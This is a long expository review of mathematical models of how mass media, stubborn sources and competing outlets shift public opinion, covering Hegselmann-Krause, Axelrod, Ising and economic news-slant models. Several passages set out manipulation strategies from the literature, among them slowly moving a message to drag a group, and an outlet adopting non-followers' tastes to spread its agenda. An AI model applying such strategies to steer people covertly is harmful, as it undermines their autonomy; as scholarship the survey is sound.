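Suppose four people all hold the opinion 0.5 and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule with a confidence bound of 0.2, where a gap of exactly 0.2 still counts as close enough. A source fixed at 0.9 is 0.4 away from them and moves nobody. Now let the source begin at 0.7. Each person averages four opinions of 0.5 and one of 0.7:

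$$\frac{4 \times 0.5 + 0.7}{5} = 0.54$$

The source then moves to 0.74 and the group follows to 0.58. As long as the source stays 0.2 ahead, the group moves 0.04 a period, reaching 0.70 after five periods, 0.78 after seven and 0.82 after eight. Once the group is at 0.70, a source at 0.9 is within range. If 0.9 was the source's real position all along, it could start stating it openly after five periods and still draw the group to 0.9.

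Bautista (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics with Manipulative Agents*, gives the general speed limit. If $K$ manipulative agents lead a group of $N$ ordinary ones, the group can move at most

$$\frac{K\varepsilon}{K+N}$$

per period. The fraction $K/(K+N)$ is the source's share of each person's attention, so a source with a share $b$ moves people by at most $b\,\varepsilon$. A source that goes any faster loses its followers. With five people in the example instead of four, the group gets only as far as 0.533 in the first period. A source that went on to 0.74 would be out of range, and the group would stop. A source that picks up followers along the way must therefore slow down as the crowd grows. Bautista uses a moving message of this kind to simulate a shift in the Overton window, the range of positions that a public considers acceptable.

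Khateri, Pourgholi and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Stubborn Agents on Bounded Confidence Opinion Dynamic systems*, prove that a stubborn minority can bring everyone to within one confidence bound of any chosen opinion in a finite time, even if people start with different opinions. The minority starts at one end of the scale and moves slowly to the other, collecting everyone on the way. It then leads the whole group back to the chosen opinion.

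With one stubborn agent among 100 and a confidence bound of 0.2, the speed limit is 0.002, so crossing the scale takes 500 periods and the whole operation takes up to about 750. The proof requires constant confidence bounds. If they shrink over time, the stubborn agents must keep slowing down to stay in range, and Khateri and colleagues can no longer guarantee success.

### The campaign problem

A real campaign has a deadline. Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Opinion Control*, ask what a single strategic source can achieve by a fixed date. In each period $t$ the source broadcasts one opinion $u(t)$ between 0 and 1, and people treat it as one more person's opinion. The source wants as many people as possible to be inside a target interval $[\ell, r]$ at the end of period $T$:

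$$\max_{u(0),\dots,u(T-1)} \; \bigl|\{\,i : \ell \le x_i(T) \le r\,\}\bigr|$$

Hegselmann and colleagues' test case has 11 voters, placed at intervals of 0.1 from 0 to 1, who follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule with a confidence bound of 0.15. Three parties stand at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and voters choose the nearest. A source that supports the middle party therefore needs voters to be between 0.375 and 0.625. They had expected to solve this case quickly and move on to serious problems, but they could not solve all of it.

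| Periods until the vote | Most voters the source can win |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 6 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | at least 8, maximum unknown |
| 10 | all 11 |

One of several methods tried, mixed-integer linear programming, rewrites the problem as linear inequalities with some yes-or-no variables, such as whether one voter hears another in a given period. Standard software can then search for the best campaign and prove that no better one exists. A ten-period campaign needed about 23,000 variables. The computer took nearly 33 hours to prove that no campaign can win more than six voters in six periods.

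Their "strongest-guy" method considers far fewer campaigns. In each period, the source either broadcasts the centre of the target interval or picks one voter and pulls that voter towards the centre as hard as possible, by broadcasting an opinion exactly one confidence bound away from the voter's own. This leaves 12 choices per period, or about 62 billion ten-period campaigns. The method found a campaign that wins all 11 voters in ten periods, and the linear programming software also found one when given a day to run.

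A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best campaigns and makes random changes to them, won at most nine voters, and only with carefully tuned settings. Another method planned three to five periods ahead, took the first step and then planned again. It won at most eight, so a source that wins everyone must at some point make moves that look wrong when judged by the next five periods alone.

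The best campaigns had no recognisable pattern. In the strongest-guy solution for ten periods, the source first pulls the voter who started at 0.2, then broadcasts the centre twice, then pulls the voter who started at 0.9, and then pulls four more voters before the second-to-last period. The best plan for one deadline is generally not the beginning of the best plan for a later one. More time can even reduce the number of voters the source can win. In one randomly generated case, it could win five voters in two periods, only three in three periods, and seven in four.

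The problem is hard because a tiny change in one message can put a voter just inside or outside someone's confidence bound, which changes every later period. Even a rounding error can do this. Hegselmann and colleagues found a campaign that appeared to win ten voters, but it won four when calculated with exact fractions instead of the computer's usual rounded decimals. Under DeGroot's rule with equal weights, the same 11 voters all land in the target interval after one period, and the source hardly affects the result.

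Without a deadline the task becomes easy again. Hegselmann and colleagues prove that one source can win all $n$ voters within $(2n+1)/\varepsilon + 2$ periods, provided that the starting opinions and the target are at least $\varepsilon$ away from the ends of the scale. For 11 voters and a bound of 0.15 this is about 155 periods. For a million voters it is over 13 million, because the source has only as much weight as one voter. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use to such a source. A broadcaster that takes a fixed share of everyone's attention avoids this problem because its speed limit $b\,\varepsilon$ does not depend on the number of listeners.

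### A broadcaster on a platform that sorts people

In the models so far, anyone can meet anyone. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* (Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues, 2023) adds a broadcaster to Sîrbu's earlier model, in which a recommender makes people more likely to meet those who already agree with them. The simulations use 100 agents, with 100 runs for each setting. After each meeting between two agents, there is a fixed probability $p_m$ of contact with the broadcaster, which again affects only agents whose opinions are within the confidence bound of its own.

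Without algorithmic bias, the number of opinion groups rose as contact with a moderate broadcaster at 0.5 became more frequent (higher $p_m$), although the broadcaster was expected to reduce division. It gathered a large group at 0.5 too quickly for that group to draw in people at the extremes, who remained as small extremist minorities. With algorithmic bias, occasional contact with the broadcaster reduced the number of groups, but frequent contact raised it again.

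An extremist broadcaster at 0 divided people more than a moderate one. At a confidence bound of 0.2, the number of groups rose from about two towards three as contact became more frequent. The extremist broadcaster most easily won over open-minded people, meaning those with a larger confidence bound. At a bound of 0.5 and with no algorithmic bias, everyone ended up at its position.

Algorithmic bias made the broadcaster's group smaller, because people outside its range met fewer people inside it. Pansanella and colleagues conclude that recommenders seem to help a population avoid complete manipulation. This supports the earlier suggestion from the voter models that personalisation protects people from broadcasters, though it does so by dividing them. The protection also depends on the broadcaster never changing its message. Pansanella and colleagues did not test one that does, which could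 adjust its message to reach each group in turn and would rely less on its followers to spread it.

### How much control a real source could have

To plan the ten-period campaign, a strategist must know all 11 opinions, the confidence bound and the exact rule by which people change their minds. For the slow sweep, a source only needs to know the smallest confidence bound in the population and its own share of attention. If it is unsure of either, it can move more slowly, which takes longer but can still bring everyone to its position.

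The same is true of moderate noise. A slow-moving source can leave a margin for random changes in opinion, which would ruin a campaign that depends on exact distances. If the opinions of the four people in the earlier example fluctuate by up to 0.05 around their average, a source that stays 0.15 ahead of the average keeps all of them in range and still moves them by about 0.03 a period. Noise may even help a fixed source, because people can drift into its range at random.

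Anchoring is a stronger limit. Suppose everyone has anchoring $a$ and gives the remaining weight to the average described above. A source that stays one confidence bound ahead pulls the group forward by $(1-a)\,b\,\varepsilon$ each period, and the anchor pulls it back by $a$ times the distance it has already moved. The two balance when the group has moved by

$$\frac{(1-a)\,b\,\varepsilon}{a}$$

In the example, where $b$, $\varepsilon$ and the anchoring are all 0.2, the group stops at 0.66 however long the campaign lasts, just short of the 0.70 at which a source at 0.9 would come within range. A source with 1 percent of attention would move the same people by less than 0.01. The proofs that a single source can win everyone all leave out anchoring. Experiments suggest that people do have some, so these proofs overstate what a source could do. As with a fixed source, the limit holds only while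 the anchors do not move.

Hegselmann and colleagues raise the moral objection that their own work could help people manipulate public opinion. They answer that their source can only state opinions in public, and that people with good aims face the same problem, such as health authorities planning a measles vaccination campaign. They accept that the worry about misuse is justified, but argue that professional disinformation agencies already exist and probably learn, so the public should know what such campaigns can achieve in order to protect itself.

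The source in Hegselmann and colleagues' model is also insincere, since it states whatever opinion will have the most effect. They consider a rule that would allow it to state only opinions close to its true one, and point out that it would still have to plan the best campaign within that limit. In some cases, though, no permitted opinion would move anyone. For example, a source whose true opinion is 0.9 and that may depart from it by at most 0.1 cannot broadcast anything below 0.8. That is 0.3 away from four people at 0.5, so none of them would move. The rule would stop a propagandist in this position, but also a health authority trying to win over sceptics by starting closer to their view.

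## Why can a mass media message make a culture more diverse?

Under bounded confidence, people ignore a source whose opinion on one question is too far from their own. In Robert Axelrod's model of culture, people have many opinions and habits, and they ignore a source only if they share none of them with it. Although this barrier looks much weaker, simulations of the model showed that sending everyone the same message can leave a population with more separate cultures than sending no message, a result that puzzled researchers for a decade.

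### How Axelrod's model works

In *The Dissemination of Culture*, Axelrod (1997) wanted to explain why cultural differences persist if people become more alike whenever they interact. Each agent's culture is a list of $F$ features, such as language, religion and style of dress, and each feature takes one of $q$ possible traits. Agents sit on a square grid with up to four neighbours each and start with random traits. The model then repeats three steps.

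1. Pick an agent at random, and then one of its neighbours.
2. Let them interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they have the same trait.
3. If they interact, the agent copies one trait on which they differ.

*Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model* (Peres and Fontanari, 2009) gives the example of an agent with culture 13255 and a neighbour with 13425. They share three of five features, so they interact with probability 3/5. If the agent copies the neighbour's third feature, its culture becomes 13455, and the next interaction has probability 4/5.

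When an agent copies a trait from one neighbour, it can lose a trait it shared with another. Two neighbours with nothing in common stop interacting, and only a change that one of them picks up from someone else can reconnect them. The process ends when all neighbours are either identical or completely different, and the borders between cultures are then permanent.

The outcome depends mainly on the number of traits, $q$. With five features, simulated populations end up with a single culture if $q$ is below about 25 and with many cultures if $q$ is above that. With ten features, the threshold is about 55. Lanchier (2012) proved in *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited* that a population of agents on a line stays highly fragmented if traits sufficiently outnumber features.

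This diversity is fragile. Peres and Fontanari report that all agents became identical when Kennedy let completely different agents interact, and that Klemm and colleagues removed the borders between cultures by occasionally changing a trait at random. Flache and Macy (2008) found in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* that diversity survives much more of this noise if several neighbours influence an agent at once.

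### Adding a message

Axelrod (1995), in *Potential Extensions of Axelrod's Culture Model*, suggested adding a broadcast message and asked how effectively it would promote homogeneity. Shibanai, Yasuno and Ishiguro tried this in 2001 and concluded that mass media "would rather contribute to creating differences in the long run". González-Avella, Cosenza and colleagues (2007) quote this conclusion as surprising in *Information Feedback and Mass Media Effects in Cultural Dynamics*.

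The simplest version is in *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence* (González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci, 2005). It treats the media as an extra neighbour of every agent, with traits that never change. Physicists call such a constant outside influence an external field. An agent interacts with this media neighbour with probability $p$ and with an ordinary neighbour with probability $1-p$, following the usual rule in both cases.

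The main example has 2,500 agents, ten features and 35 traits. Without a message, the population settles on one culture, which could be any of the $35^{10}$ possible ones. With a weak message, everyone adopts the message's culture. Above a strength of $p \approx 0.05$, the population divides, and the number of cultures grows as the message gets stronger. Groups that match the message survive but shrink.

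Peres and Fontanari showed that the threshold is an artefact of small grids. They used five features and five traits, for which small simulations put the threshold at about 0.03, and ran grids of up to 3,000 by 3,000 agents. At $p = 0.01$, grids of up to 600 by 600 looked uniform, but separate cultures appeared in grids larger than 1,000 by 1,000. For small $p$, the number of separate groups per agent in a very large grid is approximately

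$$260\,p^{4.38}$$

At $p = 0.01$ there is one group for every 2.2 million agents, so a simulation of 2,500 agents would almost never contain one. A message of any positive strength produces some diversity if the population is large enough. Peres and Fontanari could not yet explain why.

### The agents a message cannot reach

They gave the answer two years later. An agent with random traits differs from the message on any one feature with probability $1 - 1/q$, so it has nothing in common with the message with probability

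$$\left(1-\frac1q\right)^F$$

| Features $F$ | $q = 2$ | $q = 5$ | $q = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |
| 50 | almost none | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Agents that share no trait with the message never respond to it directly. In the 2005 example, with ten features and 35 traits, they are 75 percent of the population. If agents hear only the message ($p = 1$), it converts everyone who shares at least one trait with it and leaves the rest unchanged. *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained* (Peres and Fontanari, 2011) starts from this extreme and examines what happens as the message gets weaker. Agents then interact more with their neighbours, who can pass on a first trait from the message to those who had none, and the message can then influence them directly. A stronger message leaves less time for these interactions, which are what unite the population.

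An example with two people shows the mechanism. Suppose that the message is 111, Anna is 122 and Ben is 322, and that they have no other neighbours. Ben shares nothing with the message, but he shares two traits with Anna. If he copies her first trait, the message can reach him. If Anna hears the message twice before they talk, she becomes 111 and has nothing left in common with Ben. A calculation over all possible sequences shows that the two end up with permanently different cultures 0.3 percent of the time when the message's strength is $p = 0.1$ and 65 percent of the time when it is $p = 0.9$. In both cases an average of about one of them adopts the message, so its strength mostly affects whether they end up with the same culture.

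Pineda and Buendía's loud source loses people under bounded confidence in much the same way.

However, calling this result "diversity" overstates it. With five features and five traits, Peres and Fontanari always found one giant group that matched the message, surrounded by tiny groups of about three agents each. For small $p$, the share of agents outside the giant group is about $1820\,p^{4.6}$, which is 0.2 percent at $p = 0.05$. The earlier studies counted groups, which gives a group of three agents the same weight as the giant group.

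The count also hides preference capture. Without a message, this population would settle on one of 3,125 equally likely cultures, so it would match the message by chance in only 0.03 percent of cases. With a message at $p = 0.05$, the culture is more diverse by the usual measure, but 99.8 percent of agents match the message. Even at $p = 1$, 67 percent match it. Most agents do not match the message when there are many traits, as in the 2005 example, where only 25 percent would match a message that replaced all conversation.

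### Messages that reach everyone

If unreachable agents cause the effect, it should disappear when the message can reach everyone. Mazzitello, Candia and Dossetti, in *Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift in a Model for Social Influence*, tested this by changing the probability that an agent responds to the message to

$$\frac{\text{shared traits} + 1}{F + 1}$$

With ten features, an agent that shares nothing with the message now responds to it one time in eleven. They also added random changes of trait. When these changes were frequent enough to keep the population fragmented on its own, a stronger message brought a majority to its culture, the opposite of the 2005 result. When they were rarer, the population became uniform even without a message. (Mazzitello and colleagues call the uniform state "polarized", whereas González-Avella and colleagues use that word for the fragmented one.)

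Mazzitello and colleagues then compared the model with a real campaign that promoted vasectomy in Brazil through television, radio, flyers and an electronic billboard. Kincaid, Merritt and colleagues, in *Impact of a Mass Media Vasectomy Promotion Campaign in Brazil*, report that the average number of operations a month rose by 108 percent during the six-week campaign. Mazzitello and colleagues took two years of monthly figures from a major clinic in São Paulo, scaled the highest month to 1 and plotted them alongside the share of agents in the model's largest group. Both curves rise steeply during the campaign and fall afterwards.

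This is weak evidence for the model. Mazzitello and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the parameters and the time scale arbitrarily, with 500 rounds of the simulation standing for a month. With that much freedom, many models of a temporary push would produce a rise and a fall. The two curves also measure different things. The model's curve shows how many agents agree with the message at a given moment, and it falls because they drift away. The clinic's curve shows how many men had the operation that month, which can fall because the men who were ready for it have already had it, even if nobody has changed his mind.

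An earlier campaign fits the model less well. *The impact of mass media advertising on a voluntary sterilization program in Brazil* (1989) describes ten weeks of magazine advertisements in São Paulo, during which the number of vasectomies doubled. The number then settled at 54 percent above its original level, whereas the model's population keeps becoming more disordered after the message stops. The Communication Initiative's summary of the later campaign reports that television accounted for 58 percent of referrals while the campaign ran, and that afterwards friends and relatives were again the largest source, at 43 percent. These figures are consistent with conversation continuing the effect of a broadcast, but they don't test Axelrod's rule.

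Rodríguez, del Castillo-Mussot and Vázquez (2008), in *Induced cultural globalization by an external vector field in an enhanced Axelrod model*, also guarantee the message an adjustable amount of overlap with everyone, on the grounds that advertisers design their material to have something for every taste. They fix the message's share of contacts at one in five, so a more appealing message doesn't reduce how often people interact with each other.

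They also add a confidence level $C$. Agents accept a trait that belongs to the message with probability $C$, even when it comes from a neighbour, and give up such a trait with probability $1-C$. When confidence is high and the guaranteed overlap is large enough, everyone adopts the message. When the overlap is tiny and there are many traits, even a fully trusted message fragments the population again, a result that supports Peres and Fontanari's explanation.

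Low confidence can produce a uniform population whose culture has nothing in common with the message, which Rodríguez and colleagues call "negative publicity". This follows fairly directly from their rule. At $C = 0.15$, agents who are about to copy one of the message's traits accept it only 15 percent of the time, and agents who already hold one give it up 85 percent of the time when a neighbour offers an alternative.

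### Messages that follow the audience

For each feature, Shibanai's message took whichever trait was most common in the population at the time. In *Local versus global interactions in nonequilibrium transitions*, González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues compared this kind of message with a fixed one, in populations that would reach a single culture on their own. When the message is weak, the population still reaches a single culture in both cases. A fixed message brings everyone to its own culture, whereas with a message that tracks the majority, the population can end up with any culture, depending on how it started.

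*Revisiting the effect of external fields in Axelrod's model of social dynamics* (Peres and Fontanari, 2012) found that the two kinds of message nevertheless produce the same amount of fragmentation in large populations. When traits start out random, the most common one has barely more than an equal share of the population, so a message made of the most common traits has hardly more in common with the average agent than a random message does.

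Peres and Fontanari also dispute the conclusion by González-Avella and colleagues that an extremely weak message would completely unite a population that stays divided without media, provided the population is large enough. In larger simulations with two features and eight traits, Peres and Fontanari found that the number of groups per agent fell only from 0.425 to about 0.36. A weak message reopens some of the frozen borders, but most of them remain.

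A message that tracks the majority among each agent's own neighbours does unite people. González-Avella and colleagues interpret it as local television. Peres and Fontanari object that it is just a majority vote among neighbours and hardly a mass medium. Their objection seems right, since a local station broadcasts the same programme to every household.

An outlet with an agenda can combine the two approaches. Pinto, Balenzuela and Dorso (2015), in *Setting the Agenda*, treat the ten features as the sections of a newspaper. The outlet never changes its trait on the first feature, which is the view it wants to spread, but it can adapt the other nine to attract readers. With 60 traits per feature, about 85 percent of agents initially share nothing with a random message. Pinto and colleagues compared three strategies at $p = 0.01$:

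- An outlet that changes nothing wins slightly under 25 percent of the population.
- An outlet that adopts the traits most common among people who already share its view wins slightly more than 25 percent.
- An outlet that adopts the traits most common among people who don't yet share its view wins everyone.

An outlet gains little by adapting its message to its existing followers, because it already reaches them. If it adapts to non-followers instead, it wins over 75 percent of the population in about 4,000 time steps and the rest in roughly 4,000 more. The last holdouts have little in common with one another, so the outlet ends up imitating a few of them at a time and becomes less like its existing followers. Adapting one randomly chosen feature per time step works almost as well as adapting all nine.

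Everyone eventually shares all ten of the outlet's traits, but nine of those, on topics such as sport, fashion and food, came from the audience. The outlet only changed the audience's position on the one topic it cares about. Counting cultures or measuring how closely people match the outlet would not show this, because both methods treat the ten features alike.

### Real audiences

In Axelrod's model, people can easily have nothing in common with a broadcaster, because traits start out random and the modeller decides how many features to include. With ten possible traits per feature, 59 percent of people would initially share nothing with the message if there were five features, but only 0.5 percent would if there were 50. Real traits are also not random. If everyone, including the broadcaster, speaks the same language, nobody can lose that trait, because there is no other language to copy.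 Everyone can then always interact with everyone they meet. The message no longer makes the culture more diverse, but the model also no longer produces the lasting diversity that Axelrod set out to explain.

People who share a language still ignore some broadcasters and some of their neighbours. A realistic barrier to influence would have to come from the traits that matter most to them, such as religion or party. *Weighted Axelrod model* (2023) criticises the original model for treating all features as equally important, and gives them different weights. In a country divided by religion or party, a partisan channel, like the 2005 message, could be unable to influence much of the population directly.

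More airtime could then backfire if it replaces conversation. In the model it is assumed to, since each meeting with the message means one fewer with a neighbour. But real broadcasts can also give people something to talk about, so more airtime might help the message reach more of the people who never tune in.

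## Does competition between sources prevent capture?

Almost every broadcaster so far has had no rival. Competition is the usual remedy for a source with too much influence, and DeGroot's rule gives a first idea of how well it works. Suppose everyone gives a share $b_1$ of their attention to a stubborn source at $s_1$ and a share $b_2$ to another at $s_2$. Everyone then ends up at

$$\frac{b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2}{b_1 + b_2}$$

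Neither source sets the outcome alone, but people's starting opinions still have no effect on it.

Even with anchoring, a rival can stop one source from setting all opinion without giving people's own views any more weight. The earlier public, with anchoring of 0.05 and views averaging 20, settled at about 59 when a source at 80 had a tenth of the remaining attention. If a rival at 0 takes half of that source's share, the public settles at about 33, but its own views still make up 34 percent of the result. If the rival instead gets its own tenth of the remaining attention, taken from conversation, the public's own views make up only 21 percent.

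### Two opposed sources

That calculation assumes that everyone divides their attention between the sources in the same way. Zheng and Porter let people favour the nearer one. Their sources stay at $+M$ and $-M$ on a scale from −1 to 1. At each step, a randomly chosen agent meets another agent with probability 0.9, under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule, and one of the sources with probability 0.1. If the agent's opinion is $x$, the source is the positive one with probability

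$$p_+(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5x}}$$

This is 50 percent for an agent at 0, 73 percent at 0.2 and 92 percent at 0.5. The agent then moves halfway towards the source, however far away it is.

The simulations always ended in one or two large groups. With $M = 0.5$, two groups formed if the confidence bound was below about 0.5, and one formed if it was above. When $M$ was above about 0.4, the single group drifted from the middle towards one of the sources at random and stopped part of the way there, though nothing in the set-up favours either side.

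To see why, treat the whole group as one person at $x$. The average position of the messages it hears is $M\tanh(5x/2)$, and Zheng and Porter derive the speed of the drift as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{0.1}{4}\Bigl[M\tanh\Bigl(\frac{5x}{2}\Bigr) - x\Bigr]$$

At $x = 0$ the two sources cancel out. But if $M = 0.5$ and chance has put the group at 0.1, it hears the positive source 62 percent of the time, and the average message is at 0.12, slightly further out than the group. The group moves outwards, so it hears the positive source more often and moves further. It stops at about 0.36, where one message in seven still comes from the negative source. These messages are rarer but further from the group's position, so they balance those from the positive source.

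Near the middle, $\tanh(5x/2)$ is roughly $5x/2$, so a small lean grows only if $5M/2$ is greater than 1, which gives the threshold of $M = 0.4$. The 5 measures how strongly people prefer the nearer source. If it were 2.5, the threshold would be 0.8. If people heard both sources equally often, the group would stay in the middle wherever the sources stood, so a rival source protects people only to the extent that they hear it.

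The drift may also be a first stage. In one run with $M$ and the confidence bound both at 0.65, the group stopped drifting after about 3 million steps. After about 10 million, a second large group appeared on the other side, and it was still growing when the run ended at 50 million. This probably happened because a few people met the opposing source twice in a row by chance. By the equation above, the main group settles near 0.58. Two such meetings would move one of its members to −0.03 and then to −0.34, too far from the group for conversation to bring them back.

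### Outlets that copy or oppose the leader

Real outlets watch their rivals and adjust, and *Influence of media on collective debates* (Quattrociocchi, Caldarelli and Scala, 2013) models this by linking a network of 10,000 people to a network of outlets. Each person and outlet starts at a random position between 0 and 1. In each step, a person hears one random friend and one random outlet, and moves 30 percent of the way towards each one whose position is within the person's confidence bound. Each outlet moves 30 percent of the way towards the most followed outlet it is linked to, subject to the same bound.

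Without outlets, people reach consensus once the confidence bound is about 0.5. When outlets imitate the leader, people still reach consensus at high bounds, but division gives way to agreement more gradually as the bound rises. This effect is clearest with a few outlets and fades as their number grows. Imitation also removes much of the benefit of having many outlets, because once they have copied the leader, they all broadcast the same message, as a single source would.

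Quattrociocchi and colleagues then made half of the links between outlets hostile, so that an outlet with a hostile link to the leader moves away from it. People now never reached consensus, even with a bound of 1, at which everybody listens to everybody. They stayed divided at low bounds because they ignored one another, and at high bounds because they followed outlets that kept pushing each other apart. At high bounds, the positions of the opinion groups also never stopped shifting. Agreement was greatest at intermediate bounds. The pattern was the same with 10,000 outlets, each linked to only some of the others, as on the web.

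In most bounded-confidence models, open-minded people agree more easily. Here, open-mindedness also exposes them to every outlet in the quarrel.

### Outlets that follow their audience

Economists usually start from the audience. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like news that confirms what they believe, but also dislike slant, the selective presentation of facts. Suppose the data show $d$, the paper reports $n$ and the reader believes $b$. The reader's satisfaction at price $P$ is

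$$U = \bar u - \chi\,(n-d)^2 - \phi\,(n-b)^2 - P$$

where $\chi$ is the dislike of slant and $\phi$ the dislike of contradiction. If all readers share the same belief, the report that pleases them most is

$$n = \frac{\chi\,d + \phi\,b}{\chi + \phi}$$

This is a weighted average of the facts and the readers' belief. If unemployment has risen by 0.2 points, readers believe it has risen by 1 point, and the two dislikes are equally strong, the best-selling report gives the impression of a 0.6-point rise. A newspaper can create that impression without printing anything false, for example by running the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quoting a gloomy economist and leaving out last quarter's figure.

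In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, when readers share the same beliefs, a second newspaper lowers the price but slants the same way as the first. When readers disagree, the two papers divide the market and slant towards opposite extremes. People who read only one paper get more slanted news, but those who read both can cancel out the biases. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does. Even a monopolist would report without slant if readers wanted only information.

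In most of the physicists' models, the source stays still and people move. In this one, readers' beliefs stay still and the papers move. The two can be combined. Suppose that in each step a public without anchoring closes a share $b$ of the gap to a source, while the source closes a share $g$ of the gap to the public's average. They meet at a point where

$$\text{long-run source weight} = \frac{b}{b+g}$$

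A source that adapts as fast as its audience has a weight of 50 percent, and one that adapts ten times more slowly has a weight of 91 percent. Catering therefore lets the audience influence the source, but a source that changes slowly still has most of the influence.

Helfmann, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling opinion dynamics under the impact of influencer and media strategies*, simulate sources of this kind. Both traditional media and influencers, who are private individuals with large social media followings, drift towards the average opinion of their followers. In the main example, people move towards their medium 200 times faster than it moves towards them. If a medium and its followers had no other influences, the medium's starting opinion would therefore have a weight of 99.5 percent in the opinion they converged on. People gather first around four influencers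 and then around two media at opposite corners of a two-dimensional opinion space. Over a much longer period, the two groups and their sources slowly merge.

Evidence from newspapers supports the idea that outlets cater to their readers. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured slant in US dailies by comparing their language with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20 percent of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity for far less. In *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014) found that US newspapers in the early twentieth century used their politics to differentiate themselves from competitors, which fits the prediction that papers diverge when readers disagree.

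These findings weaken the argument that more owners mean more viewpoints, which Gentzkow and Shapiro note the US communications regulator has traditionally assumed. If papers mostly follow their readers, several owners in a like-minded town may publish much the same paper. But the 20 percent leaves most of the variation unexplained, and other studies have found that owners do influence content. Measuring what readers want also doesn't show where their preferences came from. Readers may prefer a newspaper's slant because that newspaper formed their views over decades.

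### Competition at the extremes

The distance between competing outlets depends on how many there are and how wide a range of views people will listen to. In Gallo and Langtry (2026), *Social networks, confirmation bias and shock elections*, each outlet picks a permanent position between 0 and 1 to attract the largest possible audience. People's opinions are spread evenly along this scale, and each person follows the nearest outlet if it is within $1-q$ of their own view, where $q$ is the strength of confirmation bias, the tendency to ignore whatever contradicts one's beliefs. The table, calculated from their formulas, gives the distance between the most extreme outlet and the nearer end of the scale.

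| Number of outlets | No confirmation bias ($q = 0$) | Strong bias ($q = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | anywhere | 0.1 or more |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A monopolist whose audience has no bias keeps all its followers whatever position it takes, even an extreme one. Two outlets both end up in the centre, because each gains followers by moving towards the other. A larger number have to spread out, and with three outlets and little bias, no stable arrangement exists. Strong bias moves the outermost outlet towards the edge, because it would lose its most extreme followers if it became more moderate. On this account, two outlets moderate each other if people listen widely, but further competition produces a more extreme fringe.

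Confirmation bias can also change election results when there are no outlets. In Gallo and Langtry's model, people ignore anyone too far from their starting view, give that attention to themselves, and then follow DeGroot's rule. In one example, 45 percent of voters start left of centre, 35 percent right of centre and 20 percent exactly in the middle. If everyone listens equally to everyone, all voters move to 0.42 and the left wins. With $q = 0.78$, the middle group hears only the moderates, most of whom are on the right, so it moves to 0.52 and the right wins an election held at that moment with 55 percent. Opinion later converges on 0.42 anyway, but the temporary shift has already decided the election and can have lasting political effects. In simulations with similar starting views, such a temporary upset occurred in about 60 percent of cases with confirmation bias and in none without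 it.

Competition for followers can itself reward influencers for moving towards an extreme. Helfmann and colleagues model a new influencer who starts in the centre with no followers and moves steadily to an extreme corner, ending with 18 percent of people as followers. If another influencer wants to keep the newcomer's audience small, the best strategy is to move in the same direction and take followers away, which cuts the newcomer's final share to 4 percent. The example has no comparison case in which the newcomer stays in the centre, so it doesn't show how much of the 18 percent was due to moving to the extreme. Helfmann and colleagues also say that they have not validated the model with data.

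In *How Media Competition Fuels the Spread of Misinformation* (Amini, Bayiz and colleagues, 2024), sources compete through what they publish rather than through their political positions. Two political camps control five sources each, and at every step each source publishes either facts or misinformation. Misinformation increases a source's immediate influence but lowers its credibility, which matters only to sceptical people, not to susceptible ones. The best strategy for both camps is to spread misinformation through their most partisan sources and keep their centrist ones credible, and the public polarizes. Opinion shifts away from a camp that refrains from misinformation, and if one camp publishes more of it than this strategy calls for, the other's best reply is to do the same.

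Part of this result follows from the goal that Amini and colleagues give the camps. A supporter at the far end of the scale is worth nearly six times as much to a camp as one halfway there, so both camps have a strong reason to radicalise people. Greater public scepticism helps only up to a point. Beyond that point the best strategies reverse: the camps build up the credibility of their partisan sources and spread more misinformation through their centrist ones. The public is then less polarized but sees more misinformation.

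The game always has two camps, so it cannot show whether a monopolist would mislead people less. A monopolist would not need to counter a rival's misinformation, but sceptical people could not turn to credible sources in another camp.

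## Can an opinion shift outlast the influence that caused it?

Competition can weaken a dominant source, and a regulator or bankruptcy can shut one down. In the averaging models, people with fixed anchors then drift back to the views they would have held without the source. People without anchors keep the views the source left them with, but any new source can change them. Neither group resists pressure to give up its new opinion.

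A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history, so removing a pressure does not undo the change it caused. This can happen when people imitate the majority so strongly that the majority sustains itself.

### A majority that sustains itself

The simplest example is the Ising model, in which each atom of a magnet points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. In the opinion version, people answer yes (+1) or no (−1), and a constant external field represents the media. In *Maximizing Influence in an Ising Network* (Lynn and Lee, 2016), the field represents campaign advertisements and news articles.

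Let $m$ be the average opinion, $K$ the strength of imitation and $H$ the media pressure. The mean-field approximation replaces each person's particular contacts with the population average, so everyone feels the same push towards yes, $Km + H$. A person who reconsiders then answers yes with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(Km+H)}}$$

This is 50 percent when the push is zero and 73 percent when it is 0.5. The average of the new answers is $2p-1$, which equals $\tanh(Km+H)$. Opinion stops moving when the new answers average the same as the old ones:

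$$m = \tanh(Km + H)$$

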